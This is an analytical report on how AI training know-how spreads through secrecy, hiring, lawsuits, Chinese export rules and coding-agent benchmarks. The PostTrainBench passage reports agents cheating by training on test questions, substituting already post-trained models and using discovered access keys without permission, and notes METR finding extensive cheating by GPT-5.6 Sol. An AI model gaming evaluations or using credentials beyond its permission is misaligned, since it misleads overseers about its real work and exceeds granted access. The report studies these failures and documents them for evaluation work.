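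Even if most secrets last only months, secrecy can be a growing barrier at the frontier, because the same delay puts outsiders further behind as progress speeds up. If outsiders need six months to work out each method, they are missing 30 methods when a laboratory finds five a month and 60 when it finds ten. A newcomer aiming for last year's capability can use everything that has become public since then, so secrecy mainly delays that team.

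### What people take with them

Hiring can pass on unpublished know-how, including judgment about which experiments to trust. A group that leaves together can also take some of its working routines. Anthropic's founders in 2021 included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Dario Amodei, its last author, so the company could start with people who had already trained a frontier model together. In France, former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in the spring of 2023 and released a competitive small model that September.

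Established companies pay for this experience too. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited OpenAI researchers, several of whom had worked on o1. Meta had already trained Llama 3 and could read DeepSeek's account of R1. It evidently thought the recruits had know-how it couldn't get from its own staff or from published papers, although it may also have wanted to weaken a rival.

Know-how also crosses borders when researchers change employers. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in 2025 to lead basic AI research at ByteDance. But such hires may not be essential. A 2025 study by Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China, though they could have learned from colleagues who had.

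The law slows these moves only slightly. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used such agreements in Britain to keep some staff from working for rivals for up to a year. After a year, many of the methods they knew would be out of date, but their ability to diagnose a failing training run should last much longer.

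A thief with stolen weights could also try to recruit veterans. A wealthy state could offer large salaries, but a criminal group would have much more trouble attracting people who can already earn a fortune legally.

### Trade secrets in court

So far, American prosecutors have had more success against an engineer who copied documents than one company has had against a rival that interviewed one of the company's former employees. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into a supercomputer. According to prosecutors, he also told investors that a Chinese start-up he was promoting only needed to replicate and upgrade Google's platform. That was a bold claim, because running a large cluster depends heavily on the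 particular machines and the people who look after them. To convict Ding, prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone could build the system from the files.

Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that departing employees had taken source code and other confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in February 2026 and permanently dismissed the amended one on June 15. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the amended complaint centered on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, gave while OpenAI was recruiting Li. According to xAI, OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted Li's knowledge of both.

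Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. Lin wrote that asking job candidates about earlier work was routine, and that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they did it. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. At the time of the ruling, xAI was still suing Li in a separate case, in which Li denied wrongdoing.

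The ruling doesn't permit candidates to disclose secrets, but a former employer needs evidence of more than an ordinary conversation about past work. Such conversations are a natural way to pass on unwritten practice. For example, an engineer can explain how to recognize a common fault without copying a file.

Intruders can obtain some of this knowledge without hiring anyone. Delaney and Acharya report that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers designed models. Messages between engineers can contain doubts, rejected ideas and reasons for decisions, so a thief who took them along with the weights could learn things that neither the weights nor a finished recipe would reveal.

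### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

Much of the supply of near-frontier recipes comes from Chinese companies, especially DeepSeek and Moonshot. In 2026 there were signs that this supply might shrink. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship closed, unlike those of earlier flagships. Three months earlier, it had opened Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) describes that model as the company's most powerful at the time.

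This may be less of a reversal than it looks. 吕 describes Qwen3.8-Max as the first model in Alibaba's top "Max" class with open weights, so Alibaba may have gone back to its earlier practice of keeping that class closed. 吕 also reports that Meta had returned to releasing open-weight models and promised to open its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. A company can publish its methods while keeping its weights closed, though the fullest reports have usually come with open models.

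The Chinese government could have a larger effect than any one company. RANE (2026) reports that in July officials discussed restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, and making theft or leaks of proprietary model technology a national-security offense. Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for both more openness and more attention to security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

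On October 16, the Chinese government proposed new export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 added technologies are in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already made public in open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final. The public consultation ended on November 15.

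According to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model met any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ operations of training, at least two trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten best models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the limit on weights, but their open versions would be exempt because they are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit but would not be exempt, because it is closed. DeepSeek-V4 has fewer than two trillion weights but ranks in the top ten. It would also be exempt because DeepSeek has released it.

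The computing limit would leave out many useful recipes. Beam took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the limit. But the ranking condition would cover the models closest to the frontier, however little computing they needed.

The exemption protects methods that are already public, but a new method becomes public only when a company releases it. The government could use licensing or registration to delay that release. So far it seems willing to let releases continue without serious obstacles. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases. The account also described licensing for such releases as automatic, though the government could tighten the procedure later.

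Beijing has already intervened when a company was about to leave with its know-how. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. According to 荣, Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and Manus abandoned it in August. Other Chinese founders now have reason to doubt that moving their staff abroad will free them to sell to a foreign buyer.

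If Chinese companies stopped publishing, newcomers could still use the recipes for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2, because nobody can recall the copies. The know-how barrier to building models at that level would stay about the same, or keep falling as software improved. Newcomers trying to build later models would have less published guidance, unless Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta or others published enough to replace what the Chinese companies withheld.

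## What coding agents can and cannot do on training infrastructure

A newcomer who can't read a rival's methods or hire its engineers can still get help from a coding agent. Software for training models is hard for agents to work on because one change can involve dozens of files and several GPUs, and a mistake may leave the program running normally while the model learns the wrong thing. In 2026, several research groups measured how well agents do this work.

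### Rebuilding real changes to training software

*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 36 changes that human developers had already made to three widely used packages: Megatron-LM for training, verl for reinforcement learning and vLLM for running finished models. The researchers chose large changes to core functions from 21,389 changes made since January 2025. The chosen changes altered an average of 17 files and 1,818 lines. For each one, an agent received the code as it stood just before the change and a description of what the change should do, and had 2.5 hours on a server with eight GPUs.

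To complete a task, an agent's version had to pass at least as many tests as the original developers' version. The developers' own tests were too weak for this purpose. In 24 of the 36 tasks, those tests never checked a numerical result. Fifteen of the changes were meant to save time, memory or communication, but the tests never checked the saving for 13 of them.

Deng and colleagues therefore added hidden probes, extra tests that the agent never sees. They had another agent write faulty versions of each change that still passed the official tests, and then write probes to catch them. One change to verl was meant to send only the weights that had changed since the last step to the machines that generate text. A faulty version sent 65,536 numbers when only 655 had changed. It passed the official tests but failed a probe that counted the numbers sent. The researchers kept a probe only if the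 developers' own version passed it every time, while the old code, all the faulty versions and a version with the new functions left empty failed it.

The six agents made 216 submissions. Of these, 102 passed all of the packages' official tests, but 33 of the 102 (32 percent) failed at least one hidden probe. A team that relied only on the official tests would have accepted those 33.

The table shows how many tasks each agent completed and the average fee per task at list prices. The last four models have open weights.

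| Model | Training (19 tasks) | Running models (10) | Reinforcement learning (7) | All 36 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 1 | 3 | 14 (38.9%) | $5.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 (30.6%) | $17.98 |
| HY4 preview | 8 | 1 | 4 | 13 (36.1%) | $2.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 (30.6%) | $1.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 11 (30.6%) | $13.48 |
| GLM 5.3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 (25.0%) | $13.89 |

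Each agent tried each task once, so a gap of one or two tasks means little. The open-weight models did nearly as well as the best closed one, so a newcomer without access to OpenAI's models would have lost fairly little on this kind of work.

The scores give no credit for partly completed tasks, so they probably understate how useful the agents are. On average, the agents passed between 74 and 83 percent of the tests for a task. An experienced engineer could presumably finish many of the failed attempts more quickly than starting from scratch, but a beginner might not see what was missing.

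Results also depend heavily on how the tasks are described. When Deng and colleagues replaced their own descriptions with the ones the developers had posted on GitHub, GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed none of the 19 Megatron-LM tasks. This reflects the grading more than the models' ability, because the tests call new functions by name, so an agent that wrote a working function under a different name would fail.

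Still, somebody has to decide what the agent should build. InfraDev's descriptions list every behavior that the tests check, and an agent wrote them with access to the finished change. A newcomer asking for a feature that nobody has built yet has no finished change to work from. They have to know what to ask for, including the less obvious conditions under which the feature must work. This is part of the know-how, and InfraDev's descriptions supply it to the agent.

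### Where the agents went wrong

Deng and colleagues examined the failures of all the agents except GPT-6 Sol. The most common problem was code that didn't fit the program around it, which affected 48 percent of submissions. An agent might change a function without updating the other parts of the program that used it, or leave a counter or cache in the wrong state for the next call. Official tests often missed these state errors because they checked only one call. In 15 of the 35 submissions with a state error, only hidden probes caught it.

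Another 24 submissions computed wrong numbers, all because the agent got the mathematics wrong. One produced a loss of 19.95 where the correct value was exactly zero. This surprised the researchers, who build such software themselves. In their experience, the formula is relatively easy to get right and numerical precision is harder, as it was for AuroraGPT when rounding froze some of its weights. An engineer who checks an agent's work for the mistakes people usually make could therefore miss the agent's errors.

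Some errors appeared only in a particular mode, such as when the software uses a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU work that is replayed to save time. The surrounding Python code doesn't run during a replay, so anything in it that should happen on every step silently stops. On four tasks built around CUDA graphs, 60 percent of submissions had a mode-dependent error, compared with 15 percent on the other tasks.

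The agents wrote tests for their own work in 94 of the 103 runs for which the researchers had detailed records, but fewer than 2 percent of the 5,532 individual checks measured memory, time or data traffic. An agent that was supposed to reduce a program's memory use typically confirmed only that the program still gave the right answer.

### Putting advice in a file

Deng and colleagues turned these findings into a skill, a file of written instructions that an agent reads for a certain kind of work. The instructions tell the agent to find all code that calls a function it has changed, and to test caches and counters over several calls. They also tell it to compare each new calculation with a simple version written directly from the formula, to measure any promised saving before and after the change, and to repeat its tests with CUDA graphs turned on. With this file, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 52.6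 percent of the Megatron-LM tasks, up from 42.1 percent. GPT-6 Sol had reached 52.6 percent without it.

The file records the kind of unwritten practice described earlier. Many experienced engineers would follow its advice out of habit, but few would think to write it down. A human beginner who reads it has to remember it months later and recognize when it applies. An agent can load the file before every task, and a company that runs a thousand agents can give it to all of them at no extra cost. If this works generally, a file that an experienced engineer writes in an afternoon could replace part of an apprenticeship for everyone who gets a copy.

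The evidence that the advice works is thin, though. The gain was two tasks out of 19, with one attempt at each. The researchers also suspected that OpenAI was serving a degraded version of GPT-5.6 Sol around the time they measured it, which could have lowered the starting score. And they wrote the advice after studying failures on the same benchmark, so although it contains no answers, it may help more on those tasks than on new ones.

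*PithTrain* (2026) offers a second test of written skills. It introduces a training framework designed for coding agents, with skills for recurring jobs in the same folder as the code. In one experiment, an agent had to confirm that a change to the framework had not altered the training results. This took a median of 114 steps without the relevant skill and 34 with it. Recording a profile of GPU activity took 75 steps without a skill and 36 with one. The agent succeeded in all 12 runs, so the skills saved effort here but did not enable it to do anything new.

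Researchers have tried similar aids for post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised agents' scores by adding structure to the work. One sets out explicit procedures for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and record-keeping. RSI-Dojo instead generates large numbers of practice tasks and records agents' attempts at them, so that developers can train the skill into a model rather than supply it as text.

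None of this guarantees that the know-how spreads. A laboratory can keep its skill files as private as its data mixture, so the practice is written down but still secret. Writing it down also makes it easier to steal, because a thief can't copy an engineer's habits the way they can copy a text file.

### Training software that an agent can read

Some of what a veteran knows is where things are in a large and confusing program. Megatron-LM has about 149,000 lines of code and DeepSpeed 167,000. PithTrain has about 11,000, few enough for a current AI model to read all at once. It is written entirely in Python, and each model has its own file. Megatron-LM assembles many models from shared parts that it looks up while running, which reduces repetition but makes it hard to tell which code will run at a given point.

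To measure the effect, the team gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same 20 tasks on PithTrain, Megatron-LM and TorchTitan. Twelve were questions about the code, four involved running and measuring the software, and four required adding a published design that none of the frameworks supported. One of these designs was Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA), in which each token attends only to selected blocks of the text. Adding it took a median of 57 steps and 28 minutes of GPU time on PithTrain, and 134 steps and 50 minutes on Megatron-LM. On TorchTitan it took 91 steps and 78 minutes, largely because the agent's first version ran out of memory.

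Two of the three attempts on Megatron-LM crashed because the agent added a command-line setting by hand, not realizing that the framework had already created one with the same name automatically. Many human newcomers would have made the same mistake, and engineers learn about such problems by running into them. Experience is somewhat less valuable with a framework that has no hidden behavior of this kind.

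*PithTrain* reports that its small framework trains faster than both rivals in four of five configurations, and within about 5 percent of Megatron-LM's speed in the fifth. But those configurations used at most 32 GPUs, and PithTrain supports far fewer models and types of hardware. A team moving to an unusual chip or a much larger cluster might have to add some of the complexity that the designers left out. The comparison also does not separate the effects of the code, its documentation and its skills.

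The agent eventually completed every task on all three frameworks, while newer models failed most of InfraDev's tasks. The most likely reason is that the added designs came with published reference code. The agent could compare its version with a working one, which is much easier than fitting a large change into an unfamiliar program from a description alone. If so, open code and coding agents reinforce each other, because agents can now move a method into another framework fairly easily when it has published working code, but not when it is known only from a paragraph in a report.

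### Choosing and running experiments

Besides writing the code they are asked for, training engineers have to find out what is slow or wrong and decide which experiments are worth running. *Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of this work with 85 tasks from real training and inference software, each on a single GPU. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 36.5 percent, followed by Kimi K3 at 28.1 percent.

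These percentages are not success rates. When the goal was to make something faster, an agent got no credit for merely equaling the human solution. If that solution made the program s_ref times as fast as before and the agent's made it s times as fast, the score was

ln(s/s_ref) / ln(s_ref),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Suppose the human solution was 1.5 times as fast as the original. An agent that also reached 1.5 would score 0, one that reached 1.8 would score 0.45, and one that reached 2.25 would score 1. A low average is therefore compatible with a lot of competent work.

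Claude Opus 5 scored 37.2 percent on 55 tasks confined to one file and 21.6 percent on 20 tasks that required building or improving a feature across several files. This is consistent with InfraDev, where agents had trouble making code fit its surroundings. On ten tasks with only a general goal, such as speeding up a whole system, Claude Opus 5 scored 62.9 percent. That score isn't directly comparable with the single-file score, because the agent could submit up to 16 versions and keep the best, but had only one attempt at each single-file task. Still, finding the bottleneck did not seem to be a special weakness of the strongest model, though DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 2 percent on the same ten tasks.

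Ding and colleagues looked closely at one of these tasks, in which the agents had to improve a small training run within a fixed computing budget. Opus first built a short local experiment, checked that its results agreed with the official measurement, and used it to discard weak ideas. When one change seemed to slow training down, Opus found that it had cleared a cache of compiled code, which the software then had to rebuild. When Opus repeated the comparison under equal conditions, the slowdown disappeared, and it kept the change because the model had improved.

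The weaker agents behaved more like inexperienced researchers. DeepSeek V4 Pro often changed several things at once and couldn't tell which had mattered. Qwen3.7-Max changed one thing at a time but often acted on differences no larger than the random variation between runs. Deciding which results to trust is closer to tacit knowledge than anything in InfraDev, and at least one model did it well. But this evidence comes from a close reading of three agents on one task, where running another experiment always took few resources.

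*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves still more decisions to the agent. It gave agents a small pretrained model, a test to improve its score on, internet access and ten hours on one GPU, but no starter code or training data. The agents worked with four models and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, coding, tool use, writing and health advice.

In the March 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' weighted average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. The developers' own post-trained versions of these models scored 51.1 percent. Some of the agent's gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, because without any post-training they scored 18.1 percent when given a few worked examples. The later ICML version reports 27.9 percent for the best agent.

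More recent agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports scores for three of the four models. GPT-5.6 Sol raised Qwen3-4B's score from 4.5 to 36.5 percent, while the official version of Qwen3-4B scored 44.8 percent. The agent closed about 79 percent of the gap, compared with 36 percent for the best agent in March, although the March figure covers all four models. The open-weight Kimi K3 raised Qwen3-4B's score to 30.3 percent.

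Models trained by agents already beat the official versions on some tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's version of Qwen3-4B scored 93.5 percent on tool use, compared with 84 percent for the official version. On creative writing, it scored 13.6 percent, and the official version scored 49.2 percent. An agent can see at once whether its training is improving tool use because a program can check whether a tool call is exactly right, but there is no comparable check for the quality of a story.

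The comparison favors the agents in that they train a separate model for each test, while the developers had to produce one general-purpose model. Nobody asked the agents to merge their specialist models into a single good one, as the K2 Team did. But the comparison favors the developers on compute, since official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours and the agents had ten.

In one recorded attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 made a beginner's mistake when it started a training job on about 203,000 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes the job was 38 percent complete and needed another nine hours, so it hit a time limit and produced nothing. Timing the first hundred steps would have revealed the problem within minutes. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished in time, and eventually raised the model's score on a coding test from 0 to 37 percent. The whole attempt cost $4.62 in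 agent fees.

Some agents instead cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a model that its developers had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues had another model check for forbidden data and substituted models, and they gave the runs it flagged the untrained model's score. A team without an expert to inspect the work might mistake the result of such cheating for a real improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that METR did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust.

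### Problems that held OpenAI up for a day

OpenAI-Proof Q&A is the test closest to debugging a frontier run. It consists of 20 problems from OpenAI's own history that each delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs. A problem might be a strange pattern in the training measurements, an unexplained loss of performance or a subtle bug. The model received the code and the records of the run and had to explain the cause.

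All three models compared in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 scored very poorly. The highest score was 5.8 percent, from the older GPT-5.3-Codex, so GPT-5.5 did no better than its predecessors.

These low scores are not enough to conclude that agents lack the deepest kind of know-how. OpenAI dropped the test with the release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, explaining that a review had found some problems that no one could solve under the test conditions. It did not disclose how many, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out the right correction. If half the problems were unsolvable, for instance, a score of 5.8 percent would correspond to about 12 percent of the solvable ones, which is still low. The old scores are also weak evidence about agents released since then.

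OpenAI kept a somewhat easier test of 41 real bugs from its research experiments, which originally took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5 percent and was less reliable on harder bugs. OpenAI reports a meaningful improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still solves only some of the difficult ones. An agent that finds half of such bugs could save a small team a lot of time if someone can tell its correct explanations from its wrong ones.

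The test gives the agent OpenAI's code and records along with the bugs, so it measures how well an agent works inside an organization that already has good software and logs. A newcomer's agent would have less information. For example, if nobody recorded the strength of the signals inside the model before a loss spike, even a skilled agent could not recover that data afterward.

OpenAI also tests how much agents can speed up the training of a very small language model on one GPU. The score is the percentage of the original training time eliminated, and the best human solution scores 72 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored substantially higher than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI cautions that this does not demonstrate an ability to design and operate pretraining at frontier scale.

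### Weeks of training with no second attempt

The same caution applies to every test described here. In the InfraDev and PithTrain tests, the agent gets one server with eight GPUs. In Φ-Bench and PostTrainBench it gets a single GPU, and the longest time limit in any of the tests is ten hours. By comparison, Reflection's Beam run used 6,144 chips for three weeks and was interrupted 103 times.

Mistakes waste more compute on larger clusters. The job that Claude Opus 4.5 misjudged wasted less than six GPU-hours, worth about $17, but the same mistake on Beam's cluster would have wasted about 35,000 chip-hours. Agents currently do well partly through trial and error, which an engineer in charge of a frontier run can't rely on. On Φ-Bench, the stronger models produced more error messages than the weaker ones, apparently because they tried more things.

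Feedback is also much slower in real training runs than in these tests. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* team needed two weeks to diagnose a poor choice of initial weights, while an agent on Φ-Bench learns within one round whether its idea worked. The tests don't show whether an agent would notice a slight drift after ten days, or how it would weigh the cost of stopping thousands of chips against the chance that the problem would go away.

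The tests also leave out organizational routines. The agents work alone on a task that someone else has defined, with no shifts to hand over and no colleagues to disagree with. Agents may not need these routines in the same form, since one agent can pass its notes directly to the next. But someone still has to decide when an agent may stop a training run, and no test measures whether agents use that authority well.

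Much of the gap is explained by the compute that testing requires. Testing one model on InfraDev already takes several hundred GPU-hours, and Deng and colleagues suggest reducing this by imitating larger jobs on fewer GPUs or on CPUs. Training agents for such work is difficult for the same reason. RSI-Dojo depends on many tasks with a clear result, and there are few frontier runs to learn from.

Researchers could run an affordable partial test by putting an agent in charge of a training job on 64 GPUs for a week, which would cost about $21,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job of that size would stop only about once a month, so they would have to plant faults, such as a slow machine, a corrupted block of data, or a chip that occasionally gives wrong answers. They could then compare the hours wasted under the agent with those wasted under an experienced engineer on the same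 job. The test would miss problems that appear only on thousands of chips, but the agent would have to deal with the consequences of its decisions over a week rather than an afternoon.

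## Who gains most from AI assistance

Like published recipes, coding agents lower the know-how barrier only if they save newcomers more work than they save veterans.

### Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents ran for less total time than humans worked. The figure measures running time, whether or not the work succeeds. In January, researchers used the agents mostly to write code, but since then they have also used them much more for technical help and for monitoring runs. High-level planning remains a tiny share of the agents' work.

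Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead.

Engineers often pass on unwritten practice, and some tacit knowledge, in such sessions. One of them describes a strange failure, and a colleague who has seen it before recognizes it. If an agent can recognize it too, a team without such colleagues is at less of a disadvantage.

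The evidence for this is weak, though. OpenAI calls the reports of agents' troubleshooting skill anecdotal and gives no attendance figures. Better internal software could also have reduced the number of questions, and the easy ones probably disappeared first. The agents also worked on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the people who built it were still available to help when an agent failed, which would not be true for a newcomer.

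OpenAI's researchers also still have to steer their agents. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't describe these interventions. Some may have been trivial, but an experienced researcher is more likely than a beginner to notice when an agent is on the wrong track.

Anthropic likewise reports that its models help its staff without replacing them. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as "not close to substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers. In September, Anthropic still rated Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 well below those staff. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November models helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

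The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to the same article.

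Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. But the estimate doesn't contradict what Anthropic says about its staff, because an assistant can double a team's pace without being able to replace anyone on it.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has also let agents choose their own experiments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one four billion. They had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score for a method was

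(s − w) / (c − w),

where s is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method, w is the weak model's accuracy, and c is the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct answers.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and scored 0.23. AI agents scored 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents did much better when each started from a different suggestion, however vague, because otherwise they all settled on similar ideas. The paper suggests that large numbers of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. If so, a newcomer could pay for experiments to replace some of a veteran's judgment. But Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single clear score, and each training run took less than two hours.

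The company then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but the full report calls it one of the best and lists its score as 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on the production system.

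The method relied on the strong model already having some preference between the two replies, and it failed because those preferences were too weak on production data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped.

In August, Anthropic reported better results from agents that worked directly on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct alignment failures, such as deception, in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The tests covered a narrow range of failures, and Anthropic didn't check whether the corrections would persist through extensive further training.

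Outsiders can reuse much of this work because Anthropic published the software that runs the agents, and the agents mostly improved on published methods. But outsiders have no early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 to practice on, and the failed trial on Sonnet 4 suggests that access to the real model and data can matter a lot.

### The equalizing argument

The argument that agents narrow the gap between newcomers and veterans has three premises: anyone can buy a good agent, open-weight agents are close behind the best commercial ones, and newcomers have more to learn than veterans. If all three hold, similar help should save newcomers more work.

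Anyone can usually buy a good agent, but not always for training frontier models. Fable 5.2 is available to all users for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it limited the model's help with building frontier language models. The *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and accelerator design among the restricted subjects.

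At first, users could not tell when these limits applied. Anthropic apologized and made them visible after an outcry, Willison writes, citing WIRED. Hidden limits would have been worst for beginners, who are less able to recognize a poor answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 refused the requests it flagged or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, which could still help newcomers.

Access can also end suddenly. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended both models on June 12 after a US export-control directive. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight agent that a team has already downloaded. Open-weight agents also did nearly as well as OpenAI's best on large changes to training software.

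The premise that a newcomer has more to learn is the strongest of the three. Suppose a model takes a newcomer 100 person-years and a veteran team 60, so the barrier is the difference, 40 person-years. If agents halve both figures, the barrier falls to 20. If they halve the veterans' effort but cut the newcomer's by only 30 percent, the barrier stays at 40. So agents can help veterans more, in percentage terms, without raising the barrier. A newcomer racing the veterans would care more about the ratio between the two efforts, which stays the same in the first case and gets worse in the second.

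But agents may not supply what newcomers lack. According to Kwa, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to split their time equally between coding and other work, such as interpreting results, and that every result required a fixed amount of each. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only twice as many results, and would need only twice as much code.

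METR (2026) gives two possible explanations for the eightfold rise. Coding may have become at least 23 times as fast, with the extra code adding little. Or the speedup may have been smaller and the extra code more valuable. In the first case, other work now holds researchers back, including work that requires the judgment newcomers lack. In the second, a newcomer could make up for some of that missing judgment by writing more code and running more experiments. The analysis is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it.

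### The concentrating argument

AI agents may help the leading developers most, for four reasons. These developers use stronger models before anyone else can, and they can afford to run more copies of them. They can also give their agents private code and years of records from earlier training runs. Some of their competitors are in countries where the best agents are not sold.

The leading labs clearly have stronger models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its internal models are counted. It is harder to estimate how much a few months' head start helps with work on training software, because the published tests described earlier cover only released agents.

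If agents make the frontier advance faster, they could also raise the frontier barrier while lowering the barrier at a fixed level.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models, according to Lorica. The drop is consistent with Anthropic gaining more than its rivals, but METR had special access only to Anthropic's unreleased models, so the comparison may be uneven.

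Spending matters less for the know-how barrier, since a rich newcomer can match it. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of agent time a day at public prices, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. Ten engineers each using $600 a day would spend about $1.5 million over a 250-day working year. That is a lot for a university but little for a state that can afford a frontier cluster. Mowshowitz also quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies put something like 10,000 times as much computing into using their models as ordinary users do, but this is weak evidence of how far they outspend a well-funded rival.

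Some newcomers face strict limits on which AI agents they can use, but how much this holds them back depends on the alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, but Chinese companies make several of the best open-weight agents. A Chinese newcomer can use those, so it loses only whatever advantage OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have over them.

Private records are the hardest advantage to match, because nobody sells them. Anthropic evidently thinks that details of its research would help competitors. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has commercial reasons to be cautious, so its decision doesn't show how useful such records are.

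### One agent and two archives

Suppose two teams use the same agent to train the same model on identical clusters of 6,000 chips. One team has ten years of logs and the other has none.

On the tenth day, the loss jumps in both runs. The first team's agent searches the archive and finds 60 similar jumps. The loss recovered without help in 48 of them, and in the other 12 the signals in the last layer had been growing before the jump. They are growing now too, so the agent rolls the run back at once. The second team's agent has read in public handbooks that most jumps recover, so it waits 12 hours for the loss to recover before giving up. At $2 per chip-hour, the delay costs $144,000.

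The numbers are invented, but Marin's engineers made a similar mistake when they waited for a spike to recover and it did not. Few people could search ten years of logs while thousands of chips sit idle until someone decides what to do. An agent could therefore make old records much more useful, including to recent hires who never worked on those runs.

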